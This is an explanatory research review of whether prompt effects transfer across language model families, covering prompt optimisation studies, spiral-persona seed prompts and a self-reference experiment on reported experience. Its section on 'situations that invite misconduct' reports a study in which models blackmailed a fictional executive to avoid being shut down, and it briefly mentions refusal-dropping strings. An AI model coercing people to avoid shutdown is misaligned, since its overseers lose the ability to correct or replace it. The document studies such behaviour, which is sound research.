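# Do prompt-induced behaviours transfer across language model families? Evidence without access to weights

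## What is claimed when a prompt is said to work on every model?

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, computing how likely each possible next piece is given the text so far and then picking one. Companies train these models on very large collections of text, then train them further to act as assistants. The text a user sends is the prompt, and a small change in it can change a model's behaviour considerably. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen come from separate training runs, yet a prompt that someone finds on one of them often has a similar effect on the others. People sometimes treat this agreement as evidence about what happens inside the models, including those whose internals are private. How good this evidence is depends on what they take it to show.

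In 2025, ChatGPT users were passing around short "seed" prompts that were supposed to awaken a persona that declared itself conscious and wrote at length about spirals and recursion. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez reports trying a few of these seeds on ChatGPT 5 and getting such a persona about half the time. Users also moved their personas to other companies' products. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, which retells the same investigation, lists Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude. Lopez also suggested that the "spiritual bliss" state already known from Claude models was an instance of the same phenomenon. People who see three chatbots produce the same talk of spirals will easily conclude that all three have the same thing inside them.

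That could be right, but there is a simpler explanation. Anthropic's "persona selection model" describes a language model as something like an author who can simulate a vast range of characters, including the assistant. If so, a prompt that asks for a mystic will get one from any capable model, even if the models have little else in common. Lopez's impressions fit this fairly well. Spiral personas seemed easy to get from almost any model if the user was trying, but ChatGPT 4o was more or less the only model that produced them unasked.

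### Three claims inside one conclusion

"The same prompt works on all of them, so they share a mechanism" runs together three claims, here from weakest to strongest:

1. The outputs agree. Given the same prompt, the models produce the same kind of text.
2. The models respond alike when the input is different. Delete a sentence or reword a question, and their answers shift in the same direction and by similar amounts.
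3. The internal process is the same. The models get from the prompt to the output through the same intermediate steps.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, designed a set of measurements that follows almost exactly this order. They gave eleven models from four makers yes-or-no questions about short passages, then removed one sentence at a time and measured how much each model's answer changed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the median pair of models scored 0.718 for their answers and 0.451 for how those answers changed, which suggests that the models agreed considerably less about which sentences mattered than about the answers themselves.

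Different processes often produce the same output. Suppose two students are adding 48 and 36. One adds the tens and the units separately, the other adds 50 and 36 and then subtracts 2, and both write 84. A teacher who sees only the answers cannot tell which method each student used. The teacher has to look at their working or find a sum on which one of the methods tends to go wrong.

### From text to activations to probabilities

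A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer draws on the lists for the current token and the tokens before it, and adds its result to the current token's list. The list for a token at a given layer is called an activation, or representation.

After the last layer, the model compares the final activation, *z*, with a stored list *u* for every token in its vocabulary. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the products. This gives each token a score, its logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

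P(token) = exp(*z* · *u*<sub>token</sub>) / (sum of the same expression over all tokens)

The sum at the bottom is the same for every token, so it drops out when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

log P(yes) − log P(no) = *z* · (*u*<sub>yes</sub> − *u*<sub>no</sub>)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of "yes" against "no". The right-hand side measures how far the activation lies along a particular direction, meaning a line in activation space along which some property of the text or the behaviour varies. Chlenski and colleagues base their method on this identity because it relates the log-odds, which an outsider can sometimes obtain, to the geometry inside the model.

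Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. Suppose *z* = (2, 1) and the yes-minus-no direction is (1, −1). The log-odds are 2 − 1 = 1, so the model prefers "yes" to "no" by about 73 to 27. Adding (−1, 1) changes the activation to (1, 2), which lowers the log-odds to −1 and reverses the preference to 27 against 73. Adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs, in order to change what it does, is called steering. In practice, researchers usually steer at a middle layer and let the later layers process the result. Adding (1, 1) to the original activation instead moves it just as far, to (3, 2), but the log-odds stay at 1, so a large change inside a model can leave a given answer unchanged.

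### Same answers, different methods

The two students have a close counterpart in real language models. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small models to track the order of three or five objects through a long series of shuffles and report it after each one. Each model learned one of two methods. Some combined neighbouring shuffles, then combined the results, and so on through the layers. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then used the combining method to choose among the rest. Both kinds were accurate on sequences of about the length they had trained on. In some cases the training runs differed only in the order of their examples.

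Li and colleagues distinguished the methods partly by examining the models' activations. They trained probes, small classifiers that try to predict a quantity from the activations, and found that in models of the odd-or-even type a probe could recover the parity from fairly early layers. For three objects, the geometry was unusually clean. The activations for the six possible orders formed a triangular prism, with the odd orders on one triangular face, the even orders on the other, and a single direction running between them. A probe shows only that information is present, so they also used activation patching, overwriting activations from one input with those from another and checking whether the answer changed to match.

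The difference also showed in the models' behaviour. Accuracy held up to a length close to that of the training sequences and then dropped steeply. As the sequences grew, the odd-or-even models began to get the order wrong while still getting the parity right, whereas the other models failed at both at the same length. A purely behavioural test could therefore tell the two kinds of model apart, but only if the tester knew to try long inputs and score parity separately. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that models with nearly the same output probabilities can have dissimilar representations.

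The phrase "the same process" is also less clear than it sounds. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock face, and reported two different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, replied that the apparently different solutions all carry out a single, more abstract algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then downloaded one network of each type published by the 2023 team and found nearly identical disc-shaped arrangements of activations in both. Reaching this point took more than two years, even though the networks are tiny and every weight can be inspected. A claim that GPT and Claude share a mechanism means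 little unless it specifies the level of description.

Even a single model may not have one mechanism per task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looks for circuits, the subsets of a model's components that account for its behaviour on a task. Circuits found on one variant of a task often failed on another. In all three models studied, this happened in both directions for some variants of a task that involves completing a sentence with the right person's name: each variant's circuit failed on the other. The arithmetic variants showed no such two-way failures.

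Conversely, models can hold similar information internally and still behave differently. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) compares how well a probe can tell test prompts from ordinary use with how well the model itself can when asked. In one model with a billion parameters, the probe scored 0.873, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the model's own answers were right only 50.8% of the time. Sharing one internal signal therefore doesn't guarantee that two models will produce the same outputs, as sharing the entire process would.

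### What each level of access can test

Which of the three claims a researcher can check depends on what the maker of the model allows.

| What the researcher has | What the researcher can test |
|---|---|
| Text only | Whether outputs agree, and whether models respond alike to altered inputs, by running each prompt many times and counting |
| Text and token probabilities | The same two claims, with finer measurements and far fewer runs |
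| Activations, to read | Whether the models hold similar information in a similar form |
| Weights, or permission to alter activations as the model runs | Whether the same internal steps produce the behaviour |

These levels are usually called black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but sources define them differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes log-probabilities as grey-box, together with limited views of activations. Chlenski and colleagues count log-probabilities as black-box, which is more convenient for questions about prompts because token probabilities come through the same interface as the text and reveal nothing directly about the model's layers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) adds a "de facto white-box" level, at which outsiders can run any process they like on a model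 but cannot copy its weights. That would be enough to test for a shared mechanism, but according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), current third-party evaluations typically have only black-box access.

Some leading models do not expose even token probabilities. Chlenski and colleagues could include GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a Gemini 2.5 model, but had to leave out Claude and GPT-5 for this reason. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they switch reasoning off, which they cannot do on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page also lists text as the model's only output and fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) as unsupported. An outsider can still change the prompt, count how often a behaviour appears in the responses, and compare the counts with those from another company's model, but the counts cannot directly show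 which internal steps produced the behaviour.

### Induced effects and transfer

The terms need to be fairly strict because it is easy to miscount. A model family is a set of models that share a maker and a line of pretraining, such as Llama or Claude. The line of pretraining matters because closely related models agree simply because they are related. In Chlenski and colleagues' comparison, two 70-billion-parameter Llama models scored 0.956 for agreement in their answers. The source is the model on which someone found an intervention, and the target is the model on which they then try it. The intervention may be a prompt, a deleted sentence, or training data sent through a fine-tuning service.

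An induced effect is the difference between how often a behaviour occurs under the intervention and how often it occurs under a matched control on the same model. Suppose a prompt makes the source model claim to be conscious in 90% of conversations, against 10% under a neutral prompt of similar length and tone. The induced effect is 80 points. A target model also makes the claim 90% of the time under the prompt, which looks like a perfect match, until someone runs the control and gets 88%. The prompt has induced 2 points at most. With 100 conversations per condition, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 4. A second target reaches only 45% under the prompt but 5% without it, and there the prompt has done a lot of work. Raw rates would pick out the wrong model as the one to which the behaviour had transferred. (A model that starts at 88% also has little room to rise, so the failure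 there doesn't prove that the prompt is inert.)

Transfer means that an intervention found on the source produces an induced effect of the same kind on the target without being adapted to it. Anecdotes rarely include the control needed to measure an induced effect. Futurism's *In Its Confusion* describes how ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4 both answered a question about the seahorse emoji, which does not exist, with a string of wrong emojis and self-corrections, while Google's AI Mode handled the question. A control would also ask all three for an emoji that exists, to show how much of this behaviour comes from the missing emoji.

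The control has to be free of the behaviour, which is hard to ensure. Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to reason in writing before it answers, and researchers measure its benefit against a direct answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that many models write out their reasoning even when the prompt asks for the answer alone. Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, gave long answers to 79% of competition mathematics questions under that instruction. Against this control, chain-of-thought added 2.7 points to its accuracy. The gain was 16.0 points against a control in which the researchers began the answer themselves and cut the model off after a few words. Across 29 open models, changing the control reversed which model gained more in about one in five pairs. An apparent difference between families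 in the effect of a prompt may therefore be a difference in what the models do without it.

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tests a prompt change that passes these checks, which is to send every question twice in a row. The researchers used it on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek without tailoring it to any of them. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and fell significantly in none. Padding the question with full stops to the same length did not help, so extra length was not the cause. The researchers' explanation is that these models process text from left to right, so the early parts of a question cannot draw on the later parts until the question is repeated. If so, gains should be larger when the answer options come before the question, and they were. This is decent evidence for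 a common cause, probably in a design the models share, but it all comes from outputs, and the researchers did not check the explanation inside any of the seven models. When they asked the models to think step by step, the benefit almost vanished, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. They had expected this because models that reason often start by repeating the question, even when it is sent only once.

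## Which prompts keep their effect in another model family?

Sending a question twice helped models from four companies, although nobody had chosen the method for its effect on any one of them. People usually find a prompt by trying many candidates on one model and keeping the one that scores best, hoping it will do as well on other models. Its high score may come from good advice that any model could use, a quirk of the source model, or luck with the test questions, and the score alone doesn't show which.

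Researchers try to separate these possibilities with a transfer matrix. Each row holds the prompt found on one source model, each column stands for a target model, and each cell records the prompt's effect on that target. Suppose prompt A adds 5 points to one model's accuracy and takes 3 from another's, while prompt B does the reverse. Both prompts add 1 point on average, but the effect of each depends on the model. This is called prompt-model interaction, and *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) reviews earlier evidence that it is common. In one study it reviews, agreement between different models' rankings of the same prompts was only 0.238, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). In another, the orders of worked examples that suited a model with 2.7 billion parameters had almost no relation to those that suited one with 175 billion (a correlation of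 0.05). *PromptBridge* (Wang et al., 2025) calls the loss from moving an optimised prompt to another model "model drifting".

### Optimised instructions

In automatic prompt optimisation, a program proposes instructions, tests them on sample problems and builds on the best ones. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, ran six such programs on eight models, including ones from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta. The task was to solve chess puzzles, with 559 for the search and another 559 for testing. Every search started from the same one-sentence instruction to find the best move. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the best prompt was that starting instruction. That left seven new prompts, and the researchers tried each one, unchanged, on the seven models it had not been optimised for.

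Accuracy rose in 31 of these 49 combinations, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. If rises and falls were equally likely, there would be at least 31 rises about 2% of the time. This seems to be modest evidence that optimised prompts help models they were not written for, but much of it comes from the prompt written for Jev 1.13, an unusual system that picks a move from a list instead of writing text. That prompt helped all seven other models, by between 0.18 percentage points (one puzzle in 559) and 3.10. Without it, there are 24 rises and 16 falls, and chance alone would produce at least that many rises about 13% of the time. Both percentages treat the combinations as independent, which they are not, because they share prompts and models.

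The largest of those gains came when Jev's prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.49% to 17.59%. The best of the six programs, run on DeepSeek directly, averaged only 16.28%. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained more from optimisation than any other model, 7.57 points with the best program, yet its prompt made five of the seven other models worse. How much a prompt helps its source model appears to be a poor guide to its effect on other models.

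Part of the explanation may be that the models could gain from a prompt in different ways. An answer in the wrong format counts as an error, so a prompt can raise a model's score by correcting its output format without improving its chess. Jev cannot make that kind of error, so its prompt could only help it choose better among legal moves, and advice about choosing moves has a fair chance of helping other models. The program that did best on Flash Lite, by contrast, produced short prompts that consisted mostly of worked examples. This explanation is only a guess, because Lesort and colleagues transferred each prompt as a whole and their matrix cannot show which part had the effect. In four of the six programs, the prompts were also only partly Jev's or Flash Lite's, because a ninth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, proposed the wording and the source model determined which proposals survived.

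Chlenski and colleagues ran a similar test on their eleven models and found less transfer. The models had to decide whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers used GEPA, one of the optimisers from the chess study, to write a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) for each model, then tried every prompt on every model with 400 questions. A prompt from another model lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on average, which gives no sign of a general benefit. Moving a prompt from model A to model B had a different effect from moving one from B to A. Models gave the same answer under a borrowed prompt as under the original one about 90% of the time. With so few answers changing, chance can easily move the result for a single pair of models by a point and a half, so the individual results mean little.

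Accuracy can also make two models look more alike than they are. Suppose a new prompt gives each of two models three more correct answers out of a hundred. The matrix will show +3 for both, even if one model gained questions 4, 19 and 60 and the other gained questions 7, 33 and 81. Chlenski and colleagues checked for this by comparing how far the prompt moved each model's answer on each question. On their scale from 0 to 1, optimised prompts raised the average agreement between models' answers from 0.385 to about 0.48. Agreement in which answers moved, and in which direction, was only 0.092 across a range of candidate prompts and 0.044 for the prompt that did best across models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which come from the same company, agreed closely in their answers (0.840), but the changes in their answers when the prompt changed were almost unrelated.

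The same researchers also measured whether a prompt taken from one model makes another model answer more like the first. They correlated the gap between the two models' original answers with the change in the receiving model's answers. Qwen 2.5-14B scored 0.71 on average, which they interpreted as a strong pull towards whichever model had supplied the prompt, while GPT-4o scored about zero. The high score is probably weak evidence of such a pull, because both correlated quantities subtract the receiving model's original answers. A prompt that only made Qwen's answers less extreme would therefore tend to produce a positive score whichever model the prompt came from.

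Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator*, are more optimistic. They optimised prompts on Qwen3-8B for four tasks, then ran them on Google's Gemma-4 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, and concluded that transfer "largely holds". Their scores, in per cent, make that hard to accept:

| Task | Gemma-4, Qwen's prompt | Gemma-4, own prompt | gpt-oss-20b, Qwen's prompt | gpt-oss-20b, own prompt |
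|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several documents) | 62.8 | 75.7 | 60.0 | 86.9 |
| IFBench (following checkable instructions) | 47.2 | 88.9 | 77.2 | 86.7 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 62.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 64.0 |
| PUPA (removing personal information) | 63.4 | 71.8 | 83.8 | 58.8 |

Qwen's prompt beat the target's own in two of eight cases, and Qwen's prompts averaged 63.1 against 72.6 for the target's own. The test sets were small, so the 14-point win on HoVer amounts to seven claims out of 50. The comparison is demanding because the target's own prompts had been optimised on it. Qwen's prompts might still be much better than unoptimised ones, but the comparison doesn't include unoptimised prompts, so it doesn't measure the induced effect in either model. Qwen's prompts did better on Qwen3-8B itself with its reasoning mode switched on, where they matched or beat that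 model's own prompts on three of the four tasks.

How a program searches for prompts may affect transfer as much as the model it searches on. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *No Loss, No Gain* that prompts they optimised on DeepSeek-V3 transfer better than prompts from rival methods. When five revisions in a row bring no improvement, their program shortens the prompt and replaces details tied to particular examples with more general guidance. This plausibly helps the prompt work on other models. However, a prompt can transfer better than its rivals and still lose much of its effect on another model.

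### Shortened examples

Few-shot prompting shows a model a finished piece of work and asks for another like it. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) studied how much of such an example a model needs. Their example was 1,749 characters long and showed how to break requests for Python programs into labelled requirements joined by a logical formula.

Their program deletes a chunk of the example and checks whether the model still produces the right formulas for two new pairs of requests. If the model succeeds twice, the program keeps the deletion. Otherwise, it restores the text and tries another piece, moving to smaller pieces when it can't remove any large ones. The researchers ran this on six open models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, at two temperatures. (Temperature controls randomness. At 0, a model always picks its most likely next token.)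 The program removed 65% of the characters on average, and 87% for Llama-3.3-70B.

Each shortened example was then given to the other five models, ten times per model. At temperature 0, the tests produced usable output for 22 of the 30 example-model pairs, with an average accuracy of 78.1%. The average falls to about 57% if the eight failures are counted as zero. The example shortened on Gemma averaged 96.7% on the other models, while the one shortened on Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five.

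A difference between families doesn't explain that last failure, because another Qwen model was among the five. When the search was repeated on the same Qwen model at temperature 0.5, it stopped earlier, keeping about 97 tokens instead of 63, and the resulting example averaged 93.4% on the other models. The source and target models were the same in both searches, but the first search had cut something the other models needed. Length is only part of the explanation, since an example of about 29 tokens from Llama-3.3-70B still produced usable output on four of the other five models.

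Because the program tests every cut on a single model, it removes whatever that model can fill in by itself, and another model may fill the gap differently. Yet Alfageeh and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5-72B did better with other models' shortened examples than with its own. It was right 90.8% of the time with its own and 100% of the time with those from Gemma, Mistral and Llama-3.1-8B. These results come from one example and two pairs of test requests, so the exact percentages may not apply to other tasks.

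### Irrelevant and machine-found text

A prompt can work even if it is unrelated to the task. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write system prompts about topics such as rituals, personas and tone, and discarded any that used words connected with the task. They kept the prompts that scored best on a target model, had the first model vary them, and repeated this for three rounds. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, OLMo-3-7B (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI) scored 89.7% with the winning prompt and 77.0% with the standard request to think step by step.

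Batorski and colleagues moved OLMo's prompts to two smaller models and concluded that they transfer poorly. The scores they give for the transferred prompts are indeed far below OLMo's, but the two targets are much weaker models to begin with. It is fairer to compare each target with itself:

| Test and target | OLMo's irrelevant prompt | Target's own irrelevant prompt | "Think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
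| School arithmetic, Qwen3.5-0.8B | 37.8 | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| School arithmetic, Llama-3.2-1B | 36.5 | 38.7 | 40.6 |
| Harder mathematics, Qwen3.5-0.8B | 23.7 | 24.7 | 20.0 |
| Harder mathematics, Llama-3.2-1B | 15.3 | 20.7 | 20.0 |
| Medical questions, Qwen3.5-0.8B | 38.0 | 40.2 | 42.3 |
| Medical questions, Llama-3.2-1B | 38.4 | 40.4 | 40.0 |

Only the first row shows a large loss. In the other five, OLMo's prompt comes within about 5 points of the one found on the target itself. These small gaps are weak evidence of transfer, because the targets' own irrelevant prompts mostly do no better than a standard request, so there was little effect to lose. Using a prompt on a test other than the one it was found on gives better evidence of a mismatch. With the prompt found on harder mathematics, OLMo still scored 84.8% on school arithmetic, but Llama scored only 18.1%, about half its score with OLMo's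 arithmetic prompt.

One irrelevant prompt, found on medical questions, greatly reduced accuracy on school arithmetic in all three models, to 14.2% for OLMo, 2.0% for Llama and 0.1% for Qwen. The most likely reason is the answer format. The medical questions are multiple choice and the arithmetic problems need a number, so a prompt that suits the medical questions may well contain an instruction to answer in a form that is wrong for arithmetic. If so, the models, which come from three different makers, all failed because they followed that instruction.

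The researchers also replaced the stories with near-gibberish made of digits, punctuation and consonants, with just enough English to specify the form of the answer. On a set of hard science questions, this worked about as well as the coherent text. Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with gibberish and 54.4% with a story, and OLMo scored 35.6% and 33.3%. Gibberish was much worse at making a model choose option A regardless of the question. A story about coming first got Qwen3.5-27B to do this 99.7% of the time, against 56.7% for gibberish. The researchers searched for prompts on each model separately. They found that a kind of prompt works in several families, but we can't tell from these results whether any particular string would keep its effect in another family.

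In a small experiment, Vera Zúñiga tested the effect of a particular string when there is no task to succeed or fail at. Each chain started with two random tokens. Zúñiga added the model's most likely next token, dropped the oldest token, and repeated the process. Some chains ended up repeating a single token forever. Zúñiga ran 96 chains on each of six small open models and recorded the share that ended this way, first with nothing in front of the tokens and then with a nine-token fragment of a table of contents.

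The fragment had a large effect on every model, but the direction varied. The share rose from 0.214 to 0.979 in Falcon3-1B and from 0.328 to 1.000 in Minerva-3B. The other four models started between 0.427 and 0.573 and fell to 0.016 or lower. The two models that rose had started lowest, but this pattern did not hold for a second fragment from the same document, which raised Qwen1.5-1.8B to 0.979. The first fragment had lowered that model from 0.510 to zero. Vera Zúñiga proposed five general patterns in all, based on the type of text or the type of model, and withdrew each when more models or texts contradicted it.

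It is unclear how much this matters for ordinary use. The chains use only two tokens of their own text as context at a time, and when Vera Zúñiga widened this to 16, four of the six models stopped settling on a single token even without a prefix. The experiment does show that the same prompt can push models in different directions, not just push some harder than others.

### Situations that invite misconduct

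Some prompts describe a situation and leave the model to decide what to do. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave sixteen models from several companies access to the email of a fictional firm. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that afternoon. The researchers adjusted the wording to make Claude misbehave more often, so Claude is the source. With the same prompt, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79%.

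These effects are far larger than any in the chess matrix, and they probably don't just reflect a high background rate of blackmail. In a control version with no threat of replacement and no conflict of goals, the models did not blackmail the executive. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the original scenario, so the researchers adapted it, and the two models then resorted to blackmail in only 9% and 1% of runs. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached 12% on an adapted version. These three results don't strictly test transfer, because the researchers changed the prompt to suit the models. But they do show that two models from the same company can differ more than Claude and Gemini do. The blackmail rates of GPT-4.1 and o3 are about 70 percentage points apart, though on different versions of the scenario.

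The high-scoring models may have scored high because they all understood the plot in the same way. The story contains a threat, a secret and a deadline, with one obvious way to connect them. As with the spiral personas, this is a more ordinary explanation than a shared drive for self-preservation, but the rates alone are not enough to tell which is right.

### Is it the meaning that carries over?

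Together, these results make it plausible that a prompt's effect transfers when it comes from the prompt's meaning rather than from incidental details of form. The blackmail scenario is meaningful and worked on models from five companies. Jev's prompt would also fit if it is mostly chess advice. The best order for a set of examples is an incidental detail, and it hardly transfers even between model sizes. The nine-token fragment has opposite effects on different models.

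Sensible instructions often fail to transfer. One of the winning HotpotQA prompts that Liu and colleagues evolved on Qwen3-8B contains instructions to identify the key question, find the relevant information, check it for consistency and give a short answer. Nothing in it is specific to Qwen. Yet the HotpotQA prompt they moved to other models scored 13 points below Gemma's own prompt and 27 below gpt-oss-20b's. The prompts that Chlenski and colleagues optimised were also instructions for a task that all eleven models were attempting, but on average they did slightly more harm than good. Flash Lite's chess prompt contained worked examples of correct moves, which are surely meaningful, yet five of the seven other models played worse with it.

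The effects of a prompt's form sometimes transfer well, too. Repeating a question helped even though the second copy adds no meaning. The shortened examples also suggest that form matters. The logical formulas and the labels that number the requests and requirements remained after cutting more often than the notes explaining how each request related to the one before. Alfageeh and colleagues conclude that the models relied more on the example's layout than on its content. In most combinations, a different model could work from what was left.

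A more promising explanation is that a prompt transfers when it gives the target model something it lacks and can use. A repeated question would do that for any model that reads from left to right. An example shortened on Gemma still contains what Mistral needs to produce the format. This would also explain why good advice can be useless, since a model that already checks its facts gains nothing from a reminder and may do worse if it follows six prescribed steps. However, the explanation is easy to fit to results that are already known. Testing it would require identifying in advance which models lack what a prompt provides, then showing that the prompt helps those models and not the others.

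If this explanation is right, the most common kind of transfer is also the weakest evidence of a shared mechanism, because any competent reader can use a clear instruction or follow a plot. An arbitrary string that nobody could interpret but that had the same specific effect across many families would be much harder to explain this way. The best-known candidates are strings that make models drop their refusals, but their success varies a good deal with the pair of models. The nine-token fragment is entirely arbitrary, and it failed on just six.

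## What does the self-reference experiment show about GPT, Claude and Gemini?

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) found that their prompt leads GPT, Claude and Gemini models to describe having experiences, and to do so in similar words. They argue explicitly that this similarity is a sign that the models are settling into a common internal state, which others who notice a prompt working on several companies' models rarely do more than suspect. Whether or not the models really have experiences, the experiment is a valuable test of transfer because the behaviour is unusual, the effect is very large, and the researchers used controls.

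### The prompt and its controls

The researchers began each trial with an induction, a prompt meant to put the model into a particular mode. In it, they announced a "self-referential feedback loop" and told the model to focus on focus itself, stay with the present state, feed its output back into its input and avoid "abstract, third-person explanations". After the model responded, they asked it what, "if anything, is the direct subjective experience" at that point. A separate language model then judged whether the answer reported an experience.

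Three controls ended with the same question. In the history control, the model first wrote about the Roman Empire, continuously building on its earlier output. In the conceptual control, it first generated ideas about consciousness. In the zero-shot control, it got the question with nothing before it. The researchers ran 50 trials per condition on each of seven models, and the judge counted these percentages as reports of experience:

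| Model | Zero-shot | Conceptual | History | Self-referential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 100 | 22 | 82 | 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66 |

For six of the seven models, the induced effect is between 66 and 100 points with either control. Chance can't explain gaps of that size in 50 trials, and the researchers didn't adapt the prompt to any model. The prompt clearly induces the behaviour in all three families.

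Claude 4 Opus is the exception because it scored 100% both with the induction and without it. The induction's effect is therefore zero against the zero-shot control, compared with 18 points against the history control and 78 against the conceptual one. The judge may also have scored this model too leniently. In one published zero-shot answer, the model said it "cannot identify a clear subjective experience", which should count as a failure to report one, yet the judge scored all 50 zero-shot trials as reports. Either the published answers are unrepresentative or the judge sometimes counted uncertainty as a report.

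Berg and colleagues suggest that any mention of consciousness triggers Claude 4 Opus's trained disclaimer, which would explain why the conceptual control scored lowest. That is plausible, but it makes the other models' results harder to interpret. The conceptual control is supposed to show that getting a model to think about consciousness isn't enough to produce claims of experience. It can't show this if the word itself triggers a denial, because the denial makes those claims less likely.

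Self-reference isn't the only difference between the induction and the controls, because the induction also bans third-person explanations and none of the controls do. The usual denial, that an AI language model has no subjective experience, is arguably such an explanation, so a model that follows the induction has less room to deny having experiences. Berg and colleagues tried five wordings of the induction, with 20 trials for each, and got consistently high rates of reported experience. But every wording tells the model to avoid abstract or third-person description, so these trials can't separate the effect of the ban from the effect of self-reference. A better control would keep the ban and direct the model's attention to something else, such as the sound of rain. If models then reported experiences just as often, self-reference would explain little of the result.

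### What the five adjectives show

As with the spiral personas, high rates in three families don't by themselves suggest a shared state, so Berg and colleagues also looked at what the models wrote. After each induction or control, they asked for exactly five adjectives describing the model's current state, and planned to collect 20 such lists per model in each condition. They turned every list into an embedding, a long list of numbers that another model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, the cosine similarity is

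cos(*a*, *b*) = *a* · *b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

where |*a*| is the length of *a*. It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers then averaged the similarity over pairs of lists:

| Condition | Mean similarity | Pairs reported | Lists this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-referential | 0.657 | 9,591 | 139 |
| History | 0.628 | 8,646 | 132 |
| Conceptual | 0.587 | 10,731 | 147 |
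| Zero-shot | 0.603 | 12,720 | 160 |

The number of lists in the last column is calculated from the reported number of pairs. *n* lists form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each reported count corresponds exactly to a whole number of lists. Seven models with 20 lists each should give 140 lists in every condition, so some lists seem to be missing and others extra.

A more serious problem is that the counts include pairs of lists from the same model. With 20 lists per model, these make up about one pair in seven, and they don't measure agreement between families. They could account for the whole gap of 0.029 between the self-referential and history conditions if same-model pairs were about 0.21 more similar after the induction than after the history task. They could also have narrowed the gap. GPT-4o's published lists for the conceptual and zero-shot controls are identical, which suggests that models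 repeat themselves a good deal in the controls too. Averaging only the pairs from different companies would remove this bias.

The p-values are much too small whichever way the bias runs. Berg and colleagues report 1.4 × 10<sup>−55</sup> for the comparison with the history control and even smaller values for the other two. They treat the 9,591 pairs as separate observations, but each list appears in 138 pairs, so one odd list lowers 138 similarities. As a rough guide, using the number of lists as the sample size reduces the test statistic from 15.8 to about 1.9 for the history control, and from 38.5 and 35.1 to about 4.6 and 4.1 for the other two. The usual threshold for significance is about 2. Even these reduced statistics are too large, because 20 lists from one model are not independent either. A proper analysis would correct for that clustering.

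The gaps over the conceptual and zero-shot controls, 0.070 and 0.054, are probably more than noise for these seven models. The gap over the history control, the control most like the induction in form, may be only noise.

The lists also agree because a model asked to describe its state apparently reuses words from the instructions it has just followed. The induction contains the words "focus", "present", "self-referential" and "disciplined", and Gemini 2.5 Flash's published list is focused, present, recursive, self-referential and disciplined. "Present" appears in the published lists of six of the seven models. The history prompt includes the phrase "an informative text", and six of the seven lists produced after it include "informative". Because the history prompt also supplies suitable adjectives, this reuse would explain why the history control comes closest to the self-referential condition.

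The other controls were also less scattered than one might expect. With no induction, all seven published lists contain "analytical". There is only one list per model and condition, but the lists show that models from three companies can converge on a word without entering any special state.

### Is it an attractor?

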